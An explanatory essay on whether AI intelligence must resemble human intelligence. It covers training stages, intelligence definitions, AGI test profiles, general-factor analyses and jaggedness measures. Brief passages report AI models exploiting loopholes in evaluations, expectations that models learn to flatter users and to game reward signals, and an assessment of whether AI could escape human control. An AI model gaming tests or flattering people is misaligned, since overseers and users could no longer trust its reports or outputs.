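# Must artificial intelligence resemble human intelligence? Uneven abilities, unfamiliar minds and AI safety

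## The question, and how current AI systems are made

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as proving theorems, holding a conversation or planning a journey. Humans are the only highly intelligent creatures anyone has studied at length, so predictions about advanced AI usually start from what people can do and want. Philosophers and computer scientists have long asked how far to trust that starting point. The question now matters in practice for AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because misunderstanding how an AI works can lead people to fear the wrong things or feel safer than they should.

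In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Claude, the company's general-purpose AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Observers immediately disagreed about what this meant. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, calling the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He reasoned that the methods should carry over to anything with a definite test, and that building better AI has definite tests. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) argued similarly that skill in mathematics has much in common with skill in AI research, so AI systems may within months be good enough to start improving themselves.

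The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, thought most of this excitement was misplaced. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stressed that an exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months. He also pointed to the software that checks proofs step by step and the vast library of checked mathematics behind it, neither of which has a counterpart in medicine or business. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the journalist Williams (2026) left open whether the proof is a sign of approaching superintelligence or whether AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

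Yudkowsky and Marcus reach different conclusions, but both think it matters that a computer can test the result. They disagree about how much else a computer can test, and in particular about whether AI research is more like mathematics or medicine in this respect.

### Four kinds of resemblance

Someone who says that AI must resemble human intelligence may be making any of four claims:

- An AI that matches people at difficult tasks will also match them at the tasks people find easy, so its abilities have the same spread as a person's.
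- An AI reaches its results through the kind of process that goes on in a human mind, so its inner workings are like ours.
- An AI goes wrong where people go wrong, and generalises as people do, carrying what it has learned over to new cases in the way a person would.
- An AI has human motives: it wants the sorts of things people want, such as survival, status or company.

These claims are largely independent, as a pocket calculator shows. It adds two numbers column by column and carries the one, much as a schoolchild does on paper, so its method is fairly human. The resemblance is deliberate. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) explained the digital computer as a machine meant to do whatever a human clerk could do by following a book of fixed rules. But the calculator's range of abilities is nothing like a person's, since it can only do arithmetic.

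A chess engine has the same aim as its human opponent in a thin sense, which is to win, but it pursues that aim differently. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used what Marcus calls brute force, working through enormous numbers of positions that no grandmaster would stop to consider. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah point out that later neural networks, which began with random settings, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without any human examples.

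A chatbot that sounds upset is a harder case. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced panicked text while playing a Pokémon video game, and Marks and colleagues note that the panic seemed to accompany worse reasoning and decisions. A flustered human player also makes poor decisions, so the errors are somewhat alike. The text is much weaker evidence about motives, because a system that has learned from human writing can produce the words a person in trouble would write, whether or not it wants anything or dreads losing. Even the resemblance in errors is inconsistent. When similar systems could already do advanced mathematics, they still sometimes ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", mistakes that an educated adult with the same mathematical ability rarely makes.

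### From predicting text to solving problems

Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT are all built on large language models. A large language model, or simply a model, is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. When the network's output is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over a vast number of these adjustments, the network learns to detect patterns, without programmers specifying the patterns or writing rules for it to follow. In a network that processes images, for example, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to whole faces.

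Engineers call the units "neurons", but they are only loosely inspired by biological brains, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. The name can lead people to overestimate the resemblance. Turing addressed a similar mistake in 1950, when people attached importance to the fact that computers and nervous systems both use electricity. He pointed out that the computer Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century was entirely mechanical but, apart from its speed, equivalent to the electrical ones. Turing concluded that the shared use of electricity was superficial, and that people looking for real similarities should compare mathematical function.

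Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of mostly human-written text. It receives the beginning of a document, such as a book, a news article, a piece of computer code or a web forum conversation, and has to predict how the text continues. Marks and colleagues explain why this teaches a model more than how to finish sentences. A document may begin with the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the first lines of a worked solution, and continuing it correctly requires the procedure for long multiplication. Continuing the record of a chess game requires the rules of chess. In another example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants for himself. A sensible continuation depends on keeping track of what each of them knows and wants, so pretraining also teaches a model to simulate many different characters, which researchers call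 personas.

A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. It answers a question only if the document looks like one in which somebody would answer. In one early method, developers exploited this by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that the most probable continuation was another helpful reply.

Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent, makes such preparation largely unnecessary. Developers give the model conversations and adjust its weights to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful or false ones less likely. The AI researcher Karpathy (2025) recounts in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that by the start of 2025 all the large laboratories did this in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback,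 people compare or rate replies, and their judgements determine which ones the training rewards.

During 2025 the laboratories added another major stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics exercises with known answers or programming tasks with a set of tests. Karpathy calls this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model generates attempts at each problem, including the intermediate steps. The program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. No person has to demonstrate a solution, and a demonstration might not help much, because nobody knows in advance which sequence of steps suits a model best. Through this training, models began to break problems into smaller calculations and to go back and try another approach, which looks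 like reasoning to a human reader.

Karpathy attributes most of the progress of 2025 to this stage. Laboratories could run it for far longer than the older kinds of post-training, and they gave it computing power they had set aside for pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* broadly supports this account. It found that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model works on a question, and less from making models larger. Karpathy also describes the rewards as impossible to game, which is probably too strong. A program that marks code can only check what its tests cover, and the safety report found that it had become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

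Pretraining uses large amounts of human writing, which is a reason to expect human-like output. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards any method that gets the right answer, including methods no person would use. It works only where a checker exists, so it would be unsurprising if models trained this way became much better at proofs and programs than at work that nobody can mark automatically.

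It is uncertain how far post-training moves a model away from its human material. Many developers believe that it mostly draws out abilities the model already had. Marks and colleagues review mixed evidence. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, which fits that belief. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles appeared to learn to solve them from scratch.

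### Human traits and human standards

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that may not have them. A person who concludes from Gemini's panicked text that the program was frightened is anthropomorphising it. Anthropocentrism means treating human abilities or ways of thinking as the standard for all intelligence. The two are easy to confuse because both put human beings at the centre, but an anthropocentric person may refuse to see any human trait in a machine. For example, the argument "It doesn't think the way we do, so it isn't really intelligent" judges the machine by a human standard without attributing human traits to it.

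Reasoning about an AI in human terms is not always a mistake. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to ascribe beliefs and goals to the underlying network, but sensible to ascribe them to the assistant character it portrays, just as readers discuss what David wants in the story about Linda. Whether this is good advice depends on how much of an AI's behaviour the character explains, which they say they do not know.

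Turing recognised the problem with judging machines by human standards in the same paper that introduced the best-known test for machine intelligence, the "imitation game". In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing raised the objection that a man pretending to be a machine would fail immediately, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. A machine might likewise fail to pass for a man even though it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong and did not really refute it. He replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play the game well. On this reasoning, passing is evidence that a machine is intelligent, but failing shows very little, since an intelligent machine of an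 unfamiliar kind might fail too.

One of Turing's sample exchanges shows how odd the standard is. The player has to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. A machine that made this mistake would imitate a person better than one that added correctly.

### Assuming likeness, and assuming that difference is weakness

Arguments about AI tend to go wrong in two opposite ways. One is to assume that AI resembles people, as the columnist Munchau (2026) does in the headline *If AI can crack Riemann, it can do your job*. A person able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could presumably learn most office jobs. The same conclusion about a model needs separate evidence, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in a system trained differently. Munchau's own column gives some reasons for doubt. He observes that AI has not replaced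 radiologists, although the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once predicted it would, and that it has yet to produce an interesting mathematical question. AI may still come to do most jobs, but the proof alone is weak evidence that it will. People also assume likeness when they predict motives, for instance that a powerful AI will crave power because ambitious people do, or that it will become kinder as it becomes wiser.

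Other people see a real difference between AI and human beings and conclude that the AI must be incapable or harmless. Confident claims about what AI cannot do have sometimes proved wrong. Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came a little over two years later. Marcus's present argument is more careful, and his point about checkable results is serious, but his comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the model that worked on the proof belongs to a family of general-purpose systems that also write software and hold conversations.

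An AI system that is unlike us can still be harmful, because it needs only the abilities that a particular harm requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current AI as "jagged", meaning that it excels at difficult tests but fails at some basic tasks. Yet in one competition the report cites, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. For other harms, a missing ability may matter a great deal. According to the report, AI systems could not yet escape human control because they lacked the necessary capabilities. That judgement rested on evidence published before December 2025, and the report adds that the systems were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

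## Whether intelligence is one quantity or a profile of abilities

People often say that this year's AI model is smarter than last year's, or that some future model will be smarter than any human. Such rankings require intelligence to be a single quantity, like height. If a system instead has many separate abilities at different levels, an ability profile describes it better. The profile lists the level of each ability without averaging them into one score.

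Researchers disagree about whether intelligence is one quantity or a profile of abilities, partly because they define it differently. Some define it without reference to humans, while others measure it against a human being.

### Definitions that leave humans out

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from definitions that psychologists had proposed over the previous century. Most described someone pursuing goals in surroundings they do not fully know. Legg and Hutter condensed these definitions to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed this as a formula.

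Legg and Hutter use "agent" to mean anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a program or a person. The environment is whatever the agent deals with, and it responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one head, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and guess differently. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

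They define the universal intelligence of an agent as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, averaged over any chance events.
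- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because no short program can.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
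- Σ means "add up", and Υ is the resulting score, which lies between 0 and 1.

Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure. It earns a high reward in chess, a fairly complex environment that carries little weight, but can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic learning program that just records which actions have earned rewards would score higher, because it could exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. They were unsure how well people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, so a person might not score far above some learning algorithms.

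The score is a definition rather than a usable test, because no program can compute K for every environment. At best, a tester could estimate the score by trying an agent on a large sample of environments.

The formula covers infinitely many environments, so it cannot give them all equal weight. To justify favouring some of them, Legg and Hutter appealed to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. For example, someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

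Favouring simplicity also allows an agent to perform very badly in nearly every possible environment and still rank close to the top. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the rest determines almost the whole score.

A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter represent by a "reference machine". Chess takes many instructions to describe in most languages, but only one in a language with a built-in command for chess. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

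Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some restriction on the reference machine, the choice of machine can change an agent's score almost without limit. One of their constructions uses an environment where the agent's first action leads either to the highest reward forever or to no reward at all. They choose a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on its first action. Similar constructions can bring any agent that a computer can run close to the maximum score, including one that does nothing, and can push AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine, close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter call these reference machines unnatural, but they had no accepted account of what a natural one would be. The definition avoids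 using humans as the standard of comparison, but its scores depend on the choice of machine instead.

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge and experience it already has. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts his argument that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, measure skill rather than intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. A test at the end would score them equally, but Chollet's definition distinguishes them by how much practice they needed.

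Legg and Hutter's formula also favours fast learners, since a slow learner misses out on rewards. But it doesn't lower an agent's score for what the agent knows at the start. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could score well by memorising what AIXI would do for the first part of its life. By Chollet's standard, this agent would have very little intelligence, because it learns nothing. This matters for language models, which are pretrained on a vast amount of human writing. An excellent exam result might be due to a model's skill at working things out or to an enormous amount of preparation.

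### Measuring AI against an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its co-authors include Marcus and researchers who are much more worried than he is about powerful AI, such as Yoshua Bengio.

To make the definition measurable, they turned to psychometrics, the science of testing mental abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of human test results, divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten abilities worth 10 points each, so that a score of 100 means AGI. They tested GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, and GPT-5, its 2025 successor:

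| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics, at roughly the level of school and early university work, and zero for storing new memories. This profile would be very strange in a human colleague. Users often don't notice the gap, because a model can take in a very long text at once, such as all the code for a program, and refer back to it while it works. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think this one is inefficient and fails on tasks that build up context over days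 or weeks.

Legg and Hutter had already objected to testing machines this way. Intelligence tests for people rely on the assumption that the person taking them has more than a set of special methods for answering common test questions. This is a safe assumption about a person, but a machine might have only those methods and be nearly useless at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to limit the problem by defining broad tasks instead of one fixed set of questions, and advising testers to reword questions that may have been in a model's training data. This helps against memorised answers, but it can't guarantee that a test result means the same thing for a machine as for a person.

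Other researchers have criticised the definition as incomplete. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits it with a precise human standard and a long history of test design, but finds it unclear whether an AI that performs well only when prompted qualifies. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers argue that existing frameworks, including this one, do not cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

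The total also depends on how the scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues give the ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 points and still have no long-term memory, which would be a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

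Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that using the ordinary average is a mistake because it lets great strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. A system that scores 100 on one ability and 0 on another has an ordinary average of 50. Its geometric mean, the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is 0. Fourati calculated a range of averages, from the ordinary one to versions that penalize weakness even more than the geometric mean, and averaged the results. This lowered GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58, its total in the figures he used, to 24.

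Fourati supports the lower numbers by comparing them with scores on other difficult tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support, since percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other. His method also can't handle a zero, so he replaced GPT-5's zero for memory with a tiny positive number, whose size affects the result. Still, his basic point is reasonable. Whether good mathematics can compensate for a missing memory depends on what the system is supposed to do, which can't be determined from an average.

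### The case against a single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that these problems are just difficulties of measurement. Their target is what they call the linear model, in which AI begins as "narrow" systems like chess programs, rises to human level and continues upwards to superintelligence. They argue that there is no such line to climb. Their argument has several steps:

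1. The human standard shifts. People regarded mastery of chess as a high point of human intellect until machines achieved it, and then decided that it didn't require so much intelligence after all.
2. The standard is vague. Nobody knows how to add up one system's strengths and weaknesses and compare the sum with a person's. Any formula that gives a precise answer has a rival that is about as plausible and gives a very different one.
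3. It is arguably unprincipled. People learn languages easily, but they are slow at arithmetic and can hold very little in working memory. A standard built around human strengths favours whatever our species happens to be good at. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, and nobody uses them as the benchmark.
4. Dropping the human standard doesn't produce a neutral one. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no uniquely correct way to sort them into types and decide how much each type counts.
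5. There may be no single underlying ability that would make the choice of weights unimportant. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt, for example, that recognising objects in a cluttered room and solving verbal puzzles belong to one natural ability.

They conclude that a system is generally intelligent to the extent that it can reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings, and that this can vary in a vast number of respects. Legg and Hutter's informal definition is nearly the same, but the two sides disagree once Legg and Hutter convert it into one number.

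Two imaginary systems illustrate the fourth step. System A scores 9 out of 10 in mathematics and 2 in planning, and system B scores 5 in both. If mathematics has a weight of 0.7 and planning 0.3, A gets 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9 and B gets 5, so A is more intelligent. If the weights are swapped, A gets 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.1 and B still gets 5, so B is more intelligent. The two systems are level when mathematics has a weight of 3/7, or about 0.43. The ranking changes even though neither system does, and we couldn't find out which weights to use by testing the systems further.

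Some comparisons still have a definite answer. A system C that scored 10 in mathematics and 6 in planning would beat both A and B whatever the weights, as long as neither weight was negative. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise accept that chess programs are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure. Rankings become arbitrary only when each system is better at something. This is usually the case when a language model is compared with a person, but much less often when a model is compared with the version it replaced.

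Weights can also be sensible when they serve a purpose. A company that needs help with its tax returns has good reason to care more about arithmetic than poetry. The shifting standard in the first step also partly reflects people changing their minds, sometimes for good reasons. Deep Blue's victory, for example, showed that a machine could play excellent chess with very little flexibility. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument works best against someone who wants to rank intelligence in general, with no particular purpose in mind.

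They also distinguish familiar intelligence, which resembles our own, from strange intelligence, which does not. This distinction does not depend on how well a system performs. A system is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so through the same mechanisms. A chatbot might become outwardly very familiar in conversation while remaining inwardly strange. Familiarity comes in degrees and depends on who is judging. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to most people than an octopus's, but even the octopus has a body and needs to find food and a mate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI the strangest intelligence that people have encountered so far, because it did not evolve and has no such needs.

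According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, the philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant system" for an AI that is superhuman in some areas and far below human level in others. Her main example is chatbots, which have much broader abilities than a chess program and exceed people at some tasks, but fail at others that most adults find basic. To make such a system behave just like an ordinary person, developers would have to make it worse at certain tasks. Schneider therefore warns against waiting for a recognisably human AI as a sign that superintelligence is close, because such an AI may never appear.

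The word "savant" comes from savant syndrome, a label for people who combine a disability with an extraordinary skill. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people dislike the label because of the stereotypes that come with it. They also go further than Schneider may intend. Her warning is compatible with a single scale of intelligence, since two systems could reach the same level in different ways, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that a system has a definite overall level of intelligence.

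### Why test scores rise together

The fifth step of their argument can be challenged using test results. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called *g* for general intelligence, accounted for the pattern. Researchers look for such quantities with factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining differences between many scores with a few hidden factors. According to Krakauer, the leading factor in people usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation.

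If AI systems follow the same pattern, the choice of weights will matter less. A model that beats another at mathematics will usually beat it at planning too, and reversals like the one between A and B will be rare.

Language models follow the pattern more strongly than people do. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, examined 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. They found a general factor, and Krakauer reports that it accounts for about 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75%. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, using principal component analysis, a closely related method.

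Even among models released at about the same time, those that do better on one test tend to do better on the others. Newer models generally beat older ones on every test, which alone would make any two tests appear to agree, so Krakauer removed the part of each score that a model's release date would predict. The leading factor still accounted for 77%.

Not every analysis points to one factor, though. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), which made an early case for studying models in this way, analysed 29 models and found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension was the largest factor in that analysis, accounting for 33% of the variation that the tests shared. Its correlation with reasoning was 0.51 (1 would be perfect agreement),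 so the two abilities were related but clearly not identical.

The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer divided the models by release date and compared their scores on four benchmarks. The leading factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months and 64% among later ones. The last period began when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that these models pulled ahead on problems that need a long search, while older designs stayed competitive on tests of recall. This would make sense if training on checkable tasks improves some abilities more than others. But the last period contains only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor.

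These correlations count against the view that a single score for language models is meaningless. If one model is well ahead of another on several benchmarks, it will probably be ahead on a similar benchmark that neither has taken. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated, but the correlations have been strong among language models.

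Scores can rise together without one ability producing them all. New cars with more powerful engines probably also have better loudspeakers, because expensive cars have better parts. For language models, the equivalent of price is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters had higher general scores, although the benefit shrank as models grew. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies deliberately improve them on known benchmarks. Any of these could make scores rise together without a common mechanism. Psychologists have had the same argument about *g* for a century, and many accept the statistical pattern in people but deny that a single mental capacity explains it.

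The choice of tests also affects the result. The researchers who found the 75% factor took it partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Scores will correlate more strongly across written questions and coding exercises than across a set of tests that also includes remembering last week's conversation or finding a way around a building.

A high correlation between abilities also doesn't measure how models compare with people. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 95 in mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 in planning, and that a typical adult scores 50 in both. The correlation between the two abilities is above 0.99, so a factor analysis would attribute nearly all the variation to a single factor. Yet all three models are better than the adult at mathematics and much worse at planning. And if every model scored zero on an ability, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both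 did on long-term memory storage, the scores wouldn't vary and the ability would drop out of the analysis.

There can therefore be a general factor across models even though each model has a jagged profile of abilities. The factor supports calling one language model generally more capable than another. It gives much less support for calling a model generally more or less intelligent than a person, because people do not share the models' training and human abilities are related to one another for different reasons.

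### Measuring jaggedness

Jaggedness is the degree to which an AI system's strengths and weaknesses are distributed differently from people's. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a two-stage method for quantifying it.

In the first stage, Morris and colleagues compare the model with people on each task. They calculate a z-score by subtracting the average human score from the model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores are spread. A z-score of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the human average, and −1 means it is one below. On some tasks the gap would be enormous, as with a calculator doing arithmetic, and a single score could outweigh all the others. They therefore clip the z-scores at a limit such as 3, so that anything above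 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3.

In the second stage, they calculate the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores:

J = √( (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the clipped z-score on task i, and z̄ is the average of these scores. The jaggedness index, J, is 0 if the model stands in the same position relative to people on every task, and it cannot exceed the clipping limit.

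Their example uses two Gemini models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual reasoning puzzles.

| Model and test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
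| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two z-scores average about 0.49. Each is about 1.50 away from that average, so the jaggedness index is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average is 1.38 and each score is 0.91 away, so the index is 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks, and it is less jagged because the improvement was larger on the task where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker.

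The index measures only unevenness. A system that scored two standard deviations below the human average at everything would have an index of 0, and so would one that scored two standard deviations above it. Judging what a system can do also requires the average and the individual scores. This is particularly true for safety, since a dangerous ability is no less dangerous when the system's other abilities reach the same level.

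Morris and colleagues say that their figures only illustrate the method, and two tasks are too few to show much more. The index has no explicit weights, but choosing which tasks to include, and how finely to divide them, has the same effect. If the test set contained five mathematics tests, each with a z-score of 1.99, and one visual test at −1.02, Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would fall from 1.50 to about 1.12, although the model would be the same. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection about neutral weighting therefore applies here as much as it does to a score for overall intelligence.

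The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. Morris and colleagues describe the comparison group for the mathematics test as experts, since people who enter such competitions are much better at mathematics than most adults. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the clipping limit of 3 on this test. The index would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro would still be smoother, but both models would look considerably more jagged than they do against the experts.

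The method also treats humans as smooth by definition. Individual people have uneven abilities, and whole populations find some tasks much easier than others. But because every score is measured from the human average, a model with exactly the same strengths and weaknesses as the human population gets an index of 0. Measured against a baseline of octopuses or chess engines, people would be jagged. Morris and colleagues openly call jaggedness an anthropocentric concept. A human baseline is defensible for warning users that a model's abilities won't be arranged as they would expect from a person, but it gives no reason to think that human intelligence is more balanced in itself.

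They expect AI to remain jagged, but allow that this could be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system might learn to repair its own weaknesses. The fall from 1.50 to 0.91 is consistent with that possibility, but it could also have happened because developers worked harder on visual puzzles, while weaknesses that neither test covers did not improve.

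## Whether different training produces different ways of thinking

An ability profile shows how well a system performs each task, but not how it does them. A model and a person may both solve one problem, but whether they will succeed or fail together on the next depends on how each reaches an answer.

### The space of possible minds

Arguments that AI will be deeply unlike us often start from the picture of a vast space of possible minds. The picture goes back to the British philosopher Aaron Sloman. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (Sloman, 1984), he proposed studying the many mental skills that animals and machines can have, and the designs, comparable to software, that produce them, instead of drawing a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan includes the minds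 that have evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, those that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. In *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats all minds as software and concludes that there are infinitely many.

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the idea of a map of possible minds to warn against treating AI as one kind of thing. Humans are a single species with a single brain architecture, so they would all fit inside a tiny dot on the map. LessWrong's *Mind design space* notes that we can safely assume a stranger feels anger and sadness, has the usual senses and speaks a language, because our ancestors all adapted to similar pressures. AI designs have no such common ancestry, and Yudkowsky suggested that two of them might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

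Yudkowsky supported the warning with a counting argument. A trillion bits can specify about 2 to the power of a trillion mind designs. A claim that all of these minds have some property, or that none of them do, has that many chances to be false. He therefore advised against making either kind of claim.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an intelligent machine must work like a person, since that claim needs a reason that covers every possible design. It supports the stronger conclusion people sometimes draw, that any particular AI will probably be nothing like us, only if AI systems are like random draws from the whole space of possible minds. In the comments on *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General* (MinibearRex, 2012), a reader asked about a much smaller set, the AIs that human civilisation could practically invent in the near future. Almost every book in a library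 is readable, even though almost every possible sequence of a million letters is gibberish, because authors don't pick letters at random. AI developers don't pick designs at random either, and they train language models on material that people wrote. To find out where a model sits in the space, we have to look at how its developers made it.

### What shaped animals and what shapes language models

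In *The space of minds* (November 2025), Karpathy compared the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. Animals evolved to survive and reproduce in a dangerous physical world, often among allies and rivals, and he thinks this explains drives such as fear and the pursuit of status. Language models are trained mostly to imitate human text. Developers then reward them for completing tasks, and companies increasingly choose between versions by testing which ones users come back to. Karpathy expects the rewards to make models guess what kind of task they face and how to score well on it, and he expects the user tests to make them flatter people.

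He also uses the comparison to explain jaggedness. An animal has to cope with many kinds of tasks, and failing at one can kill it. A model faces no such penalty for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", so it is under less pressure to be competent at everything.

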